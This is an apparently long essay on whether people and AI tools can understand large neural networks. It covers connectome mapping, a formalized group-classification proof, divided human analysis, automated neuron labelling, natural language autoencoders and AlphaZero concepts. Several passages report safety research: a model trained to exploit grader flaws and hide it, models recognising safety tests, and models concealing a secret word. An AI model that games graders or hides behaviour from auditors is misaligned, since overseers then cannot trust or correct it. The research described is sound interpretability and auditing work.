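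The fly project was easier to divide among people than the analysis of a network would be. There is a right answer to whether two fragments belong to the same neuron, and a proofreader can often find it in the images without knowing what the neuron does. Analysts of an artificial network also start with roughly the equivalent of the finished map, because every weight is already in a file. Dorkenwald and colleagues use the map to suggest hypotheses about how circuits produce behaviour, which other experiments have to test.

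Sorting the neurons into types is more like labelling. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* treats the brain as a graph with about 15.1 million connections and discusses how to simplify it so that people or software can analyse it. The annotators identified more than 8,400 cell types, averaging about 17 neurons each. This is a much smaller reduction than 100 to one, and it groups neurons that actually resemble each other.

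The annotators could also check their work against an independent map of part of another fly's brain. An earlier version of the work, *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, confirmed 3,166 of 4,179 types (76%) this way. Some of the mismatches may be differences between flies instead of mistakes. For example, the most common cell type in a region needed for learning was almost twice as numerous in one brain as in the other. Analysts of artificial networks could similarly train the same network twice and see which groups of neurons appear both times.

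### A proof too long for one reader

The fly's proofreaders could mostly work on one neuron at a time, but a claim about a whole model may depend on thousands of findings all being right. Mathematicians have experience with this from the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), no one could read all of it from beginning to end.

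Mathematicians can divide their work easily because a theorem is a precise statement. To use a colleague's theorem, they have to understand its statement and when it applies, but they can leave the proof to the colleague. The danger is that everyone assumes somebody else has dealt with a difficult part.

Daniel Gorenstein, a leader of the project to classify the finite simple groups, wrote that the classification "was completed" in February 1981. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) calls that claim premature. One large case, the quasithin groups, was still unfinished. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormaTheoria*, write that this gap lasted more than two decades, until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it with a two-volume work. Two other mathematicians later filled in another omitted case. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre wrote in 2004 that he had been arguing for years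 with group theorists who called the classification a theorem.

In October 2026 the AI company Axiom completed a computer-checked proof of the whole classification in 24 days. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a supporting result, and say they used a different route. Huxiu dates the faulty argument to 1986 and counts 34 substantial errors in the literature. The theorem was true, but nobody had repaired the published argument for 40 years. A similar mistake in an account of a neural network might also be harmless, but nobody could count on that, because the safety claim it supports might be false.

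Nie and colleagues used AI to independently check a large portion of the classification, and their records show how hard such work is to plan. They started with three sources and had to add twelve more, which accounted for 65.6% of the pages they consulted. In the part they analysed, the typical result depended on a chain of only two earlier results, but the main theorem depended on a chain of 458. A large group can prove the simple results at the same time, and in one test, working in parallel made the job 4.2 times faster. The longest chains limit how much more time extra workers can save.

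Nie and colleagues also found that authors used one name for different objects, or defined the same object in incompatible ways. People interpreting neurons would do this constantly. For example, they might disagree about whether "deception" includes jokes and fiction. To catch such errors, the team had an independent reviewer compare each translated statement with the original source, because a statement can pass the proof-checking software and still mean something different from what the author wrote. The reviewer sent back 11 of the 14 sections from one source on the first attempt.

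Once a result passes review, their library fixes its statement, though anyone may replace the proof with another valid one. This would be a sensible rule for an atlas of neurons, since people who rely on a description need to know when its meaning changes. But the atlas would have no equivalent of the software that checks every logical step of a proof. Readers could only test whether a description predicts what the neuron does, and after a few failures they would not always know whether to correct the description or discard it.

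### Splitting one problem among many minds

The research organisation Ought tested a more radical division of labour, in which nobody works on a problem for long. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed the underlying idea that a person with little time can answer a hard question by passing parts of it to others, who pass on smaller parts in turn. If this works, a large enough group could answer questions that are too hard for any one member. An audit could then start with "Could this model deceive its users?" and divide the question until each person had only a few neurons to examine.

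In one of Ought's experiments, people worked in relay on mathematical programming puzzles. Each person had a few minutes to work and write notes in a shared document before handing it to the next. A participant told John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, that the document was mostly useless. People spent their turns trying to catch up, repeated earlier work, and made little cumulative progress. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

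This test was deliberately hard. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, predicted beforehand that a relay would take over 50 times as long to solve one of the puzzles as he would alone. He would have been considerably more optimistic if each person had had half an hour. Someone who reads neurons all year would also have far more time to learn a shared method than Ought's participants had.

Ought ran another experiment that was closer to an audit. Each participant saw a single step of an argument about a film review and judged whether that step was sound. The participants identified some bad arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, so the method was unreliable even for short arguments.

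Wentworth considers the relay's failure typical. In a 2022 essay that he called a one-sided rant, he argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knows that people are bad at dividing intellectual problems. His example is a business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better contract than the two of them. He thinks good intentions do not fix this, because most people in bureaucracies are already trying to help.

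He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, and is more optimistic about mathematics. But he objects that an approach to AI safety has to divide nearly every problem that comes up, and a single indivisible one can ruin the result. Another researcher, drawing on years in engineering teams, argued similarly that ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they explain things to each other constantly. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail, because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and someone has to know enough about both to see that.

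Wentworth also worries that as information moves up a hierarchy, claims that sound urgent or clever are likely to get passed on whether or not they are true. The more people there are at the bottom, the more such claims there will be. In an atlas of 47 million neurons, an exciting but false note about a hidden plan could reach the final summaries while an accurate note about dates and insecure code is lost.

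In reply to the essay, Shah pointed out that the staff of an ordinary bureaucracy often do not share its goals, and he thought that small teams clearly beat individuals. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, added that economists attribute most of the inefficiency of organisations to their members' different interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating, but he agreed that a small team of people like himself would do much better than he would alone. Someone else objected that companies keep hiring, which would be strange if extra people added nothing. That is a fair reply to the strongest version of Wentworth's claim, but it does not show that any particular problem can be split among many people.

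In one exchange, a commenter suggested that the scheme was vulnerable to catchy falsehoods mainly because its members could not run experiments, and Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if they could. People analyzing a neural network can run experiments. Anyone who doubts a note about a neuron can run new text through the network and see how the neuron responds, or silence the neuron and see what changes. This makes the work easier to divide than work on a contract or a business decision.

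Some of the work is easier to divide than the rest. People can describe neurons separately, and the Neuronpedia game showed that amateurs can do it. Working out why a model invented a citation is harder to split up, because the answer lies in how several parts affect each other. The Circuits collaboration, the best example so far of people explaining connections, was a small team with overlapping knowledge. A large project would do well to copy this by giving each behaviour to a team of perhaps ten people and letting teams study some of the same neurons. If three teams read each neuron on average, the reading would take three times as long, but somebody would be more likely to notice when two ordinary parts combine into something dangerous.

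### Whether a group can understand what no member does

Even if the project succeeds and the 47 summaries are correct, the person who reads them has not seen the evidence. The people who saw it each know only a thousandth of the network, so it is unclear who, if anyone, understands the model.

The philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence* discusses a similar case, a physics article whose 99 authors had measured the lifetime of a kind of particle. No author could have done all the work, and some could not have judged the parts done by others. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody knew the result. Hardwig saw two alternatives. One is that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, by trusting people who do, which means that much of what individuals know rests on trust. The other is that the group knows the result, which means giving up the assumption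 that only individuals can know things.

Either alternative would let an auditor say that "we know" a model lacks some dangerous ability. But trust in the other analysts has to be reasonable, which depends on whether they are competent and honest, and whether someone would notice if they were not. The group theorists trusted each other for good reasons and still announced their proof too early. Serre was right to demand the missing part, even though the theorem turned out to be true. An audit would need people in his position, with access to the evidence and no stake in finishing the work.

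Understanding is harder to share than knowledge. If an engineer tells me a bridge is safe, I can know that it is without understanding why it stands. Mathematicians recognise this difference too, and some were still rewriting the proof of the classification as a more coherent, multi-volume account long after it had been accepted. Axiom's version settles whether the theorem is true, but few people will learn why it is true by reading 43.1 million lines of code.

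A group might still understand a model in the sense that it can predict what the model will do in unfamiliar situations. To test this, someone could give the group new prompts and let its members consult the atlas and each other, but not run the model, before they predict the answers. The group's best analyst, working alone, and people who have never seen the atlas would get the same prompts. If the group did clearly better than both over many prompts, it would have a useful understanding that none of its members has alone. If the best analyst did just as well, the work of the other 999 people would have served only as a reference for that analyst.

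## What AI systems can read on people's behalf

A language model can describe neurons and test the descriptions. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The 1.7% figure for interpretable neurons came from this project.

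*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains the procedure, which most later work has adapted. The researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and kept the 20 that most activated a given neuron. They showed these to GPT-4, along with the activation on each token, and asked for a short explanation. They then gave the explanation to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, along with some texts without the activations, and it predicted the activation on each token. A program calculated the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

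Suppose a neuron's activations on the six words "Flights to Denver leave at noon" are 0, 0, 9, 1, 0 and 0. A simulator given the explanation "Colorado" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.99 with the actual activations. If the explanation were "words about travel", it might predict 8, 0, 8, 8, 0 and 0, and the correlation would be 0.51.

A good correlation doesn't show that the explanation captures what the neuron does for the model. The team had a stricter test for this, in which they replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones:

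score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) ÷ (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

A score of 1 means the predictions work as well as the real neuron, and 0 means they work no better than a constant. This test took a lot of computation, so the team mostly used correlations.

GPT-4's explanations of neurons were poor. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and scores fell sharply when the researchers tried the method on larger models. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the explanations that GPT-4 had been most confident about. They checked whether each neuron fired on all mentions of the stated concept and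 on nothing else, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even these explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts.

### Millions of labels

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the features of sparse autoencoders. They collected activations over 10 million tokens. For each feature, they showed 40 short passages that activated it to an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked the model for an explanation. At their prices, explaining a million features this way would cost $200.

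Testing the explanations costs much more. Simulation requires a prediction for every token, so the team developed cheaper tests in which the scoring model only has to tell text that activates the feature from other text. The prices below are for 100 passages per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer except in the last row, which uses a much smaller model.

| Test | Task | Cost per 100,000 features |
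|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | $3,600–18,700 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature | $676 |
| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the feature | $588 |
| Embedding | Measure how close the explanation and the passage are in meaning | About $50 |

At these prices, describing Kimi K2's 47 million neurons would cost about $9,400, and testing the descriptions by detection would cost about $277,000. A company that trains such models can easily afford this. People would need nearly 2,000 working years to do the same work at five minutes per neuron. But descriptions of neurons scored much worse than descriptions of features in these tests. The median detection score for the most active neurons in Llama 3.1 8B was about 0.53, and guessing would score 0.5. Goodfire's agents later described neurons far more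 successfully by running experiments on each one, which presumably costs more than a single request.

A person also labelled 100 of the features. The median detection score was 0.74 for both the person and Llama 3.1 70B, and the fuzzing scores were 0.75 and 0.76 respectively. The person did better on simulation, with 0.36 against 0.29. The model was roughly as good as the person overall, so replacing people with such models makes labels cheaper but not more trustworthy. Neither labeller was very good, since a randomly chosen explanation scored 0.51 on detection.

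Some of the errors came from the choice of passages. When the explainer was given the passages that activated one feature most strongly, it described the feature as responding to buffers, things that separate or protect. When it was given a sample of all the passages that activated the feature, its description also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The wider sample gave a worse result for another feature, whose strongest activations were plainly about food and leftovers. It led to a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored barely better than chance.

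The tests can also give the same explanation very different scores. An explanation about web addresses containing search terms scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because it didn't specify which part of the address activates the feature. When people rated a set of explanations, their ratings correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69) and much less with scores from the embedding test (0.32), which takes little compute.

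Another test is based on a feature's effects instead of what activates it. The researchers amplify the feature while the model writes and measure whether the resulting text makes the explanation easier to guess. One feature's inputs had no simple description, but amplifying it made the model write words about reputation. Features with poor fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some parts that look unreadable, like the neuron that adds "John", are easy to describe by their effects.

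### Agents that run experiments

A single request to a model produces one guess from one set of examples. An AI agent can also propose competing explanations and write new texts to test which is right.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four explanations for each feature. GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature if a given explanation is right, and the software measures the feature's response. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another text. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature as English negative contractions ending in "n't". When GPT-5 tried "won't" and "don't", the feature stayed at zero, and it turned out to respond only to "can't". Another feature responds to locks in computer code, and GPT-5 confirmed that a sentence about the lock on a door does not activate it.

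The team compared SAGE's explanations with Neuronpedia's labels on ten features from each of four layers in each of three models. They first measured how reliably a model could use the explanation alone to write text that activated the feature. SAGE did better in all twelve comparisons, with the largest gain in a late layer of GPT-OSS-20B, where the score rose from 0.12 to 0.67. They also measured how well the explanation predicted activations on new text. Neuronpedia scored between 0.52 and 0.70 and SAGE between 0.65 and 0.83, with no improvement in one comparison.

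The first measure favours SAGE because the agent practises writing activating text while it refines an explanation. It also favours narrow explanations. The explanation "the word can't" would get a perfect score even if the feature had a second, undiscovered role. The smaller gains on the second measure are therefore a better guide to how much the experiments helped.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a stricter design, in which an agent tests each explanation with 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched ones that should not. The agent ranks the explanations on seven measures, finds where the best one is weakest, and revises it. If two quite different explanations do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

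After up to four rounds of revision, a revised explanation ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weak evidence that revising helps, because up to four revised explanations competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first more often than the revision from any single round. The percentages also don't measure how much better the top-ranked explanation was.

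Individual cases are more persuasive. The original label for one feature was expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent discovered that the texts were in informal French, which the label had missed. The same system can search for features by topic, which helps an auditor who has a question about a model but doesn't know which of its millions of parts to examine. It independently found neurons that researchers had identified by hand in a model with few connections.

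### Turning an internal state into sentences

A neuron's label has to cover everything the neuron does on any text, whereas an activation verbalizer describes what a model represents at one moment. It takes the model's residual stream at a single token, a list of thousands of numbers, and produces a few short paragraphs.

Anthropic's version is the natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of the same language model. They leave the first alone and record its internal states. The second, the verbalizer, takes one of these states in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation. The third, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to recover the original numbers. The researchers score the pair by

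variance explained = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (squared error of always guessing the average state)

so that 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than the average.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be considering at the end of each. They then trained the two copies to convert between these lists and the real internal states, which raised the score to 0.3–0.4. In the main stage of training, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each state, and the training program reinforces the ones from which the reconstructor best recreates the state. This stage doesn't require correct explanations, which nobody knows. The final scores were 0.6–0.8.

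In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The verbalizer's text for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, along with related words, and had the reconstructor convert both versions into numbers. They then added the difference to the model's internal state. This made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, but it is evidence that the state described by the text influenced what the model wrote next.

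The verbalizer also helped explain a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the user wrote "vodka", the first obvious hint. The researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is one of the most convincing results for verbalizers, because the explanations led to a guess that people could check against evidence outside the model.

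Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an auditing game. The company trained a small Claude model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. An AI auditor then tried to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without the training data, the auditor usually failed, but it succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

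Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without saying so. The explanations contained such signs in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers checked explanations for 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. A false-alarm rate of 1% per explanation would have flagged 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of transcripts, so the low rate in ordinary conversations shows that the actual false-alarm rate was much lower. Making the tests more realistic reduced the share of transcripts with such signs, or left it unchanged, in all eleven tests that the researchers tried.

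NLAs take too much computing and reading time to use everywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for the main training stage with a 27-billion-parameter model. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read it all, assuming three words for every four tokens. Explaining only what has changed can reduce the reading. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues gave a verbalizer the difference between a model's internal state and that of a version trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases.

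### Useful explanations full of false claims

NLA explanations often contain invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. For each NLA, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in the explanations. But a separate model given only the explanation could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

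One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described the text as revealing someone's real name, but gave that name variously as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that broad themes were right more often than names and quotations. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens, so they advise reading for repeated themes.

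The 75% figure probably overstates how often the explanations are wrong about the model. For instance, a correct statement about a rhyme the model is planning would count as unsupported because the rhyme isn't in the text yet. But that reasoning doesn't apply to the Kristopher Ellis example.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the problem is in the training goal. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the internal state, but a false description can also contain enough. If a verbalizer wrote "Tuesday" whenever the model was reading about cats, the reconstructor would learn that "Tuesday" means cats, and the pair would score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and the scores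 fell only slightly. This makes a code based on exact wording or order unlikely. It is weaker evidence against consistent mistakes, because "Tuesday" would still mean cats after a paraphrase.

The goal can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show that when all the states have length 1, the smallest average squared error possible for a given explanation is

error = 2 − 2 × (length of the average of the states that fit the explanation)

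Suppose a state is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. With no explanation, the four directions average to zero and the error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no extra reward for this information. The team designed a different reward that credits such information. It kept much of the usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

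More training therefore does not reliably improve the explanations. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the reconstructions improved, although Anthropic's researchers had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that during training, explanations got better and then worse at revealing how a model was solving a mathematics problem, while the reconstructions kept improving. They reduced false claims by having another model reward true ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague, presumably because vague claims are seldom false.

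### Whether the explainer can be trusted

All these methods use one poorly understood network to explain another. The explanation might come from the first network's general knowledge rather than from what is in the second. The first network might also share the second's faults, especially if it began as a copy.

The auditing game shows how hard it is to rule out guessing. The target had learned about the grading flaws from made-up training documents describing an invented research paper. The NLA's own training data did not include those documents, but the researchers had started the NLA from the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of them. When the verbalizer's output mentioned known flaws in the grading system, that information may have come from the target's internal state or from the verbalizer's own weights. The auditor could use the clue either way because it was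 correct, but someone who wants to know what the model was representing when it added the chocolate would need to know which source it came from.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer two speculative reasons to trust verbalizers to some extent. A verbalizer receives a single internal state rather than the whole conversation, so it has less material for guessing. Its training also rewards it for reporting everything in that state, so it may report honestly even when the target model would lie. The researchers acknowledge that a model may contain information it can't express in words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, and a verbalizer built from that model could miss it too.

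Bazzani and Mossing have some evidence that verbalizers do more than guess. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was more accurate when it read an NLA's explanations of its own internal states than when it read the essays. The verbalizer had started as a copy of Qwen3-8B, so its explanations should not have helped if it were only guessing as that model would. But they also cite a comparison in which NLAs and several other tools were no better than the plain transcript for predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. An explanation of what a model has noticed may therefore not show what it would do in another situation.

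Labels on neurons are easier to trust than accounts of a model's internal state, because anyone can test whether a label predicts when its neuron activates. If an AI system labels a neuron "Colorado", the label can be checked even if the system is opaque or dishonest, as long as somebody else chooses the test passages and measures the activations. There is no such direct measurement for checking a claim like "the model suspects it is being tested".

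### Checks on the explanations

Prediction on new text is the most basic check, but random passages make it too easy, as with the Colorado neuron. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the work by Paulo and colleagues, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Testers need passages where "stop" follows other words to show that the explanation "the word stop" is too broad. A verbalizer's explanation should also lead to better predictions than a reader could make from the transcript alone. Each claim should be tested separately too, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) recommends, because an explanation can score well overall even if one of its sentences is false.

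Interventions test whether the explanation describes something that affects the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a note that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They edited the verbalizer's text so that even numbers earned a penalty, and added the resulting difference to the model's internal state. The model then chose odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so a simple push towards certain words can't easily explain the result. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

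A second explainer is most useful if it fails in different ways from the first. If two explainers each mislabel 10% of neurons independently, both will be wrong about only 1%. If half of each one's errors come from a shared cause, such as similar training data, both will be wrong about at least 5%. A different kind of tool is a safer check than another language model. When an NLA suggested that Opus 4.6 had ignored a calculator's wrong answer because the model had already worked out the right one, the researchers confirmed this by tracing features through it.

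People can also check a random sample. Suppose an auditor expects about 10% of the labels to be seriously wrong and wants to estimate the true rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of labels to check is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E² = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 865

where p is the expected error rate and E the margin. At 15 minutes each, this would take one person about 216 hours, or just over five weeks. The number is practically the same for Kimi K2 as for a model five times its size, so this is one kind of human work that hardly grows with the network.

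Reviewers make mistakes too. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a study of human ratings of neuron explanations, budgeted about $2.20 for each neuron and explanation, with three raters and 180 inputs, and still expected an error of 20–25% in the measured correlations. Suppose the reviewers of the 865 labels reject 5% of the correct ones and overlook 20% of the wrong ones. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the reviewers will report that 12.5% are (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05). The auditor can correct for this, but only after measuring the reviewers' accuracy on neurons whose roles are already known.

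The auditor also learns little about rare and dangerous neurons from the average error rate. If one neuron in 10,000 is involved in deception, Kimi K2 has about 4,700 of them, and a sample of 865 will probably include none. The auditor could find false alarms by checking a separate sample of neurons that the explainer labelled as deceptive. Missed cases are much harder to find. If the explainer gave harmless labels to 1,000 neurons involved in deception, a random sample of 865 would have less than a 2% chance of including any of them. The auditor would do better to start with examples of deceptive behaviour and trace which neurons produced it, regardless of how the explainer labelled those neurons.

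Two of Anthropic's researchers graded 186 NLA explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. This shows that the grader can detect whether an explanation mentions a test, but it doesn't show that the explanation is true.

### What is left for people to understand

In Anthropic's auditing game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the target, an NLA wrote the explanations, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports. Two people graded 22 reports to calibrate Opus, which then graded all the runs. People still chose the question, the rules for success and the comparisons, but they did not have to read most of the explanations.

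Someone who receives only an AI system's final report is in much the same position as Hardwig's physicists, who relied on measurements they had not made and could not always judge. But trust in an AI system has to rest on its measured error rates, since it has no professional reputation to lose. Such trust may be enough to decide whether to release a model, but not to explain how the model works.

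Scores from automated tests don't show that people understand a network's parts. A simulator may predict a neuron's activity well from a description that a person would find useless, because the simulator has already learned a great deal about how language models treat text. The direct test is to give people the description and have them predict which new passages activate the neuron.

People can still reach a real explanation when the question is narrow. For the unexpected Russian answers, the verbalizer supplied a clue, but people suspected mistranslated training data, found it, and could then state the cause in one sentence. For a whole model, machines would produce something like an atlas of neurons. One person would need 31 working years to read even one short description of each neuron in Kimi K2, so only machines would ever read most of the atlas.

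## Whether people can grasp unfamiliar machine concepts

Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and blur on the other. Researchers had no word for this pattern, so Olah and colleagues called the neurons high-low frequency detectors. The neurons are easy to understand once someone points out that photographs often show a sharp object against an out-of-focus background, so a change from detail to blur often marks the object's edge. In 2020 Olah and colleagues presented them as evidence that people can understand features that are unintuitive at first.

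A capable model may use many unfamiliar concepts, some much harder than this one. People can also use a concept correctly without knowing why it works. Most people can hear that a sentence in their own language is ungrammatical, for example, but many could not state the rule. Someone who knows why a concept works can say what its instances have in common and how it helps the network, and can often predict where it will fail. The researchers understood high-low frequency detectors this well, and anyone who follows their explanation would expect the detectors to miss an object whose background is equally sharp.

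### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts machines use with those people understand. Many machine concepts may be unfamiliar but learnable, given effort and a good explanation. They use the term "alien concepts" only for concepts that affect a model's behaviour but that no explanation could make people understand. Their principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that important alien concepts are rare or don't exist. The strong form of the conjecture is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of machine intelligence, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it.

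Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strong principle can be true only if a network works mainly by regularities that an explanation can state. They accept that some networks instead memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. People must also be able to understand any explanation that the machine's workings contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a result in computer science, that any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs given enough time and memory. Perhaps minds of a certain kind can likewise understand anything that another such mind can. Because people have limited memory, speed and attention, the principle allows them sufficient time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools.

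The comparison with computers isn't enough to establish the principle. A person with a pencil and enough paper and time could do all of a network's arithmetic. At one multiplication per second, computing the neurons that Kimi K2 uses for a single token would take about 3,300 working years. The person would then have the same numbers as the computer but might not know what they meant. Understanding the network also requires a good explanation, which the conjecture assumes exists.

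Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they give no argument for the conjecture. They also haven't defined the class of intelligences it covers, and they ask other researchers to make it precise and then prove or refute it. An experiment could hardly refute it as it stands, because people who fail to understand a feature may only need a better explanation or more time. But the pair are right that the conjecture matters, because if even the weak form is false, researchers who study networks for the sake of safety might do better to work on something else.

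### What one person can hold in mind

Dan Mossing, a research scientist at OpenAI, is less hopeful about understanding large language models. "You can never really fully grasp it in a human brain," he told MIT Technology Review in January 2026. According to the article, a model with 200 billion parameters, printed in 14-point type, would cover 46 square miles of paper, roughly the area of San Francisco.

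Mossing could be right about this even if there are no alien concepts. Nobody has every detail of an airliner in mind, but engineers can understand any part of it and look up the rest. A single concept that people can't break into simpler parts would be a more serious problem.

Suppose a feature depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions. If each condition adds a fixed amount to the total, as in the invented car detector, a person has only 20 facts to learn. If the effect of each condition depends on all the others, there may be 2²⁰ combinations to learn, or just over a million. A computer could store all the answers in 131 kilobytes, and a person could look up any of them in a printed table, but seeing one answer wouldn't help the person work out the next. It is unclear how many concepts in real networks, if any, are like this.

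People can partly get around the limits of memory by treating a familiar pattern as one thing. A beginner at chess has to remember where each piece stands, while an expert sees a castled king with a weak pawn in front of it as a single pattern. What a person can hold in mind therefore depends on what they have already learned, and an expert may be able to grasp a concept that a beginner cannot. It makes sense that the participants in the best-known attempt to teach machine concepts to people were some of the best chess players in the world.

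### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Some of what it learned is familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had not been trained on human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not have.

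They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves, so the researchers could compare the one it chose with inferior ones it had rejected. They searched for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at each step of the continuation. Here z is the list of activations for a position, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The weights stand for something that the chosen plan has more of, such as active pieces. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also kept the weights as small as possible in total, which makes most of them zero.

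Many of the resulting concepts were useless or already known, so the researchers applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's best move on less than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter tested for novelty. Using 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

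Four grandmasters, all of whom had won a world championship title, took part in the experiment. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. After trying to solve the puzzles, they studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers didn't name or describe the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
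|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
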